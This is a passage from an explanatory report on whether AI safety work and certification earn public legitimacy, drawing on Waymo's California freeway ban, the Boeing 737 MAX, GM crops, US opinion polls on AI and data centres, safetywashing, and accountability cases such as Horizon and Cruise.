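| ISO 9001 helps firms grow | Moderate | Two large comparisons agree, but customers' demands may explain both |
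| A label lowers trust in uncertified AI | Weak | One experiment, which told participants that the system had no certificate |
| Buyers will pay more for certified AI | Weak | The only real bids were for cents and for a perfect label |
| Certification gives a country's AI industry an advantage | Very weak | It relies on comparisons with industries where approval is compulsory |

A field experiment could improve the weakest of these grades. An online shop that sells AI subscriptions could show a product's certificate to a random half of its visitors, then compare how many people in each half buy and at what price. If 10% of visitors normally buy, the shop would need about 15,000 visitors in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 11%. A large shop could reach that number within weeks. A company that sells diagnostic software to 200 hospitals has too few customers for this experiment,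 and would have to use their contracts to find out whether the certificate made any difference.

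## Does safety work make AI legitimate?

An online shop can measure whether a certificate sells more AI subscriptions, but many people affected by AI never buy one. They may live next to a data centre, cross the road in front of a driverless car, or apply for a job at a company that uses AI to sort applications. They also vote and complain to regulators, so a country may find it hard to deploy AI widely without their acceptance, however well certified products sell.

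### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy is general acceptance that a technology and those who govern it are entitled to operate. Most scholars start from *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), in which the sociologist Mark Suchman described it as a widely shared perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of its society. People may see an organisation this way because they benefit from it, think it is doing the right thing, or can hardly imagine life without it.

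In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished a government's output legitimacy, which comes from good results, from its input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' say in decisions. Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between, such as whether officials act openly and answer for their mistakes. Fair procedure usually means both a say in decisions and an open process. Safety work improves results if it prevents accidents, but it improves procedure only if outsiders can see the findings and somebody has to act on them.

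Legitimacy does not require trust. A nervous passenger may distrust aeroplanes and still accept that airlines are entitled to fly them. Trust and market value don't guarantee legitimacy either. In 2017 London's transport authority judged Uber unfit to run its service and refused to renew its licence, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes. Investors valued Uber at tens of billions of dollars, and hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition supporting it.

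A system can also be accurate and still lack legitimacy. Clearview AI, an American company, matches faces against billions of photos from the internet. Its software ranked near the top of the US government's accuracy tests in 2021. That year, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Clearview had collected the photos illegally because the people in them had not consented, a problem that greater accuracy would have made more serious.

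People who expect safety work to speed up adoption usually assume a chain of four steps, any of which can fail: testing and rules reduce harm, the public learns that harm has fallen, people accept that AI companies are entitled to operate, and they use more AI.

### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo's own analysis found that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

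The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, independently compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, making Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

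On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways, saying they were an "imminent hazard to public safety" there. On 5 November, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter describes the footage in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides in other states too, although the order covered only California.

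The department had safety reasons for its decision, so the decision doesn't show that even an excellent safety record fails to earn acceptance. The 82% is an average over all roads, and Waymo began offering freeway rides to the Californian public only in November 2025. If 5% of its miles were on freeways, and human drivers crashed equally often per mile on every kind of road, Waymo could have 86% fewer injury crashes on other roads and no fewer on freeways, and the average would still be 82%.

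The absence of injuries is not very reassuring either. In June Waymo had told federal regulators about more than a dozen earlier incursions into closed freeway work zones, so November's three bring the total to at least 16. Even if none of those 16 harmed anyone, the chance of an injury per incursion could plausibly be as high as 17%.

Waymo had also failed to fix a fault it had promised to fix. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, took corrective measures and gradually resumed them from late July, but its cars kept entering work zones. The department was not especially open about the matter. Its order became public only on 17 November, after the clip of the police incident had circulated widely.

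Acceptance can fail for one use of AI without failing for another. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where the department did not change its permit.

Bryan Reimer, who studied automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans, and that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He also warned that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its past record is an imperfect guide to the safety of its current cars. In a 2019 Chinese survey, Liu, Yang and Xu estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo meets that standard by its own injury figure, which works out at 5.6 times as safe, but not by the insurers' crash figure, which works out at 3.2 times.

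### Who vouches for the evidence

Few people can check a safety claim themselves, so they rely on whoever vouches for it. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, most of the world's regulators accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's judgment that the plane was safe.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to employees whom Boeing paid and managed. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials who assessed the aircraft did not know this. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The congressional committee that investigated the crashes published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey, in which 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's work perceived undue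 pressure.

On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, the FAA assured other authorities that the MAX was airworthy. Other regulators grounded it anyway, and the FAA gave in two days later. Later that year the FAA took back from Boeing the job of approving each new MAX for flight, and it began to return part of that job only in September 2025. Passengers were more forgiving, and the MAX is again in heavy use. The certificate lost most of its credibility with foreign regulators, who understood best how the FAA had produced it.

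AI companies have a similar relationship with the people who test their models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen points out that companies have often paid their reviewers and hired away the reviewers' staff. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish with few redactions. Nguyen welcomes this but expects that neither the public nor American allies will consider the evaluators independent until they have independent funding. Nguyen proposes that the companies fund a separate nonprofit to pay the evaluators, and that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation to certify them and enforce standards.

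A self-regulatory organisation is meant to reduce public distrust, but the public might distrust it too. In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought rules the industry drafted were mainly for the companies' benefit, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. Legal powers from Congress would help, as long as the companies did not also choose the inspectors.

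### When safety is not the objection

Independent evidence may also fail to persuade people who object to something other than danger. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed some 900 publications on genetically modified (GM) crops and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were less safe than other foods. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, after funding 25 years of research. Yet in 2015, 19 EU countries used a new right to keep GM crops out of all or part of their territory. They could cite farm policy or land use without having to show that the crops were dangerous.

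Some opponents reject GM food on principle. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that 64% of an American sample opposed it, and that about seven in ten of them wanted a ban whatever the risks and benefits. More safety data would not persuade anyone who meant that literally, though some people who say so in a survey might accept GM food in practice.

Others want to know who decided to introduce a technology. In focus groups that Claire Marris and colleagues ran in five European countries around 2000, participants asked why anyone needed genetically modified (GM) crops, who would profit and why nobody had consulted the public. Many remembered that British officials had called beef safe before people began dying of the human form of mad cow disease. American shoppers, with a different history, have eaten GM food for decades without much protest. The same safety evidence was available on both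 continents, so it cannot explain the difference in acceptance.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most of the latest detailed surveys on AI are American. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports one by the University of Southern California. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a poll in which interviewers telephoned random numbers in March. Quinnipiac's September release, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), added questions about safety standards.

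These polls sampled people at random. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a larger survey that used online volunteers and weighted their answers to match the population, a method more open to error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and Gallup (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*) asked similar questions about data centres but got different results.

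| Question, in short | Source, date and number of people | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the time can you trust information from AI? | Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 | Most or almost all of the time 21%; only some of the time or hardly ever 76% |
| Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Labow, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 | Too quickly 64%; about right 25%; too slowly 8% |
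| Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | Millman, October 2026, 2,980 | Too little 76% |
| Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | Rutgers, 5 July–1 August 2026, 5,154 | Strict 59%; minimal 25% |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026, adults nationwide | Support 86%; oppose 9% |
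| Should the most powerful systems undergo independent review before deployment? | Verasight, July 2026, 1,690 | Support 89% |
| Do you support or oppose an AI data centre in your community? | Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 | Oppose 65%; support 24% |
| The same, with a neutral answer on offer | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 | Oppose 49%; support 21%; neutral 30% |
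| Do you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your area? | Jones, May 2026, US adults | Oppose about 70%, including 48% strongly |

Support for regulation varies from 59% to 89%, largely because the questions differ. Respondents could favour independent review without giving anything up, whereas in the Rutgers question the alternative to strict regulation was innovation. Even then, more than twice as many chose strict regulation. An earlier University of Maryland survey (2025) found that Americans were receptive to the argument that rules may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals for regulating AI.

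Demand for regulation is growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its result is in line with the others. In Millman's survey, 73% of daily AI users thought the government was doing too little, so the demand does not come mainly from people who avoid AI.

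Americans are much less sure who should regulate AI. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In Millman's, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and industry.

The polls on data centres differ less than they seem to. The Annenberg and Quinnipiac surveys overlapped in time, so the gap between 49% and 65% probably comes from the neutral answer that only Annenberg offered. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in the Annenberg survey and 73% in the Quinnipiac survey. Opinion then became more negative. In a Pew survey of 10,548 adults in July and August, 54% called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, and 49% thought them mostly bad for the quality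 of life nearby, up from 30% (Kennedy, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). These views may still change, because few people claim to know much about data centres (CBS News, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026).

Safety work on AI models would not address the complaints about data centres in Quinnipiac's poll. Of the people who opposed a local data centre, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. However, the poll offered only those three reasons, so it cannot show how many opponents also fear AI itself.

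### Using AI without trusting it

People are adopting AI even though many distrust it, which is a problem for the claim that acceptance leads to adoption. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Quinnipiac found in March that 51% used AI to research topics that interested them, although only 21% thought they could trust it at least most of the time.

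Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Nearly a third of workers say their job requires it. Gallup found that 46% of AI users trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults, but using AI may itself lead people to trust it. Governments such as Canada's, which call distrust the main obstacle to adoption, need better evidence than a correlation like this.

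Distrust matters more when AI makes decisions about people, because they cannot ignore a bad decision as they could a bad recipe from a chatbot. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI decide alone whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement.

Proof of accuracy may not be enough to change this. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool that was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would rely on it alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a lack of trust. Wanting both could also be sensible, since a doctor and a program may catch different mistakes. Respondents were not told that the program was better than the two together.

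The evidence therefore somewhat supports the capability-first view for consumer products, which can spread quickly among people who distrust them. It supports that view much less where people cannot opt out, or where a planning board or regulator can refuse permission.

### Acceptance that AI does not deserve

Safety work can also make a dangerous product more acceptable to the public without making it safer. For decades, American tobacco companies promoted "light" cigarettes using a standard test in which a machine smoked them and measured the tar. The measurements were genuine, but they were low because tiny holes in the filters let in air that diluted the smoke. Real smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply, and took in about as much tar as before. Many had switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had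 known this and had deceived the public.

AI developers could do something similar without falsifying a result. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the tests. A developer can therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. The public is poorly equipped to notice. In the Rutgers survey, people correctly judged an average of 48% of 12 statements about AI. Daily users scored no higher than 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

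Distrust of an unsafe system protects people, so a government should want trust to follow trustworthiness and should be wary of campaigns to raise trust without improving the systems. One way to tell serious safety work from publicity is to ask whether it has ever set the company back, for example by delaying a release or producing an embarrassing published result. Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about limitations, such as robotaxis' need for help from remote staff when they get into difficulty. But a candid company may lose customers to one that keeps quiet about its limitations.

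### Consent, redress and accountability

A certificate records an expert's verdict on a product. The people who have to live with the product usually had no part in that verdict, and the certificate gives them no remedy if the verdict is wrong.

Nuclear waste disposal illustrates what consent can add to safety work. Finnish law gave the host municipality a veto, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent repository. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 and overrode the state's objection in 2002. The government spent about $15 billion on the site and then abandoned it. Both countries did years of geological research, so safety work alone does not explain why only one of them succeeded. But Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station and the tax income from it, and a town without one might have refused. A veto also lets one community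 block something that benefits everyone else, so governments often combine it with compensation.

Consent to AI is harder to organise, because people may not know that a company is using it. About three quarters of the Rutgers respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates workers, customers or students. Disclosure is a weak form of consent if refusing means going without the job, but it at least lets people object.

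The British Post Office scandal shows what happens when people have no effective redress. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. Courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the people who ran the branches had no access to the records that might have provided that evidence. More than 900 of them were convicted, and Parliament had to quash most of the convictions by statute in 2024. Better testing would have found some of the faults, but no test finds them all, so the accused also needed a way to challenge Horizon's figures.

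Accountability means somebody must answer for a failure and can lose something because of it. Until recently, California's police could not ticket a driverless car. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to send the operating company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explains. Local officials can also keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

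Losing a permit is the heavier penalty. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of withholding part of the video. Cruise lost its permits to offer driverless rides and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later. Waymo can still operate on city streets, but to return to the freeways it must show the department that its cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has set no date for a decision.
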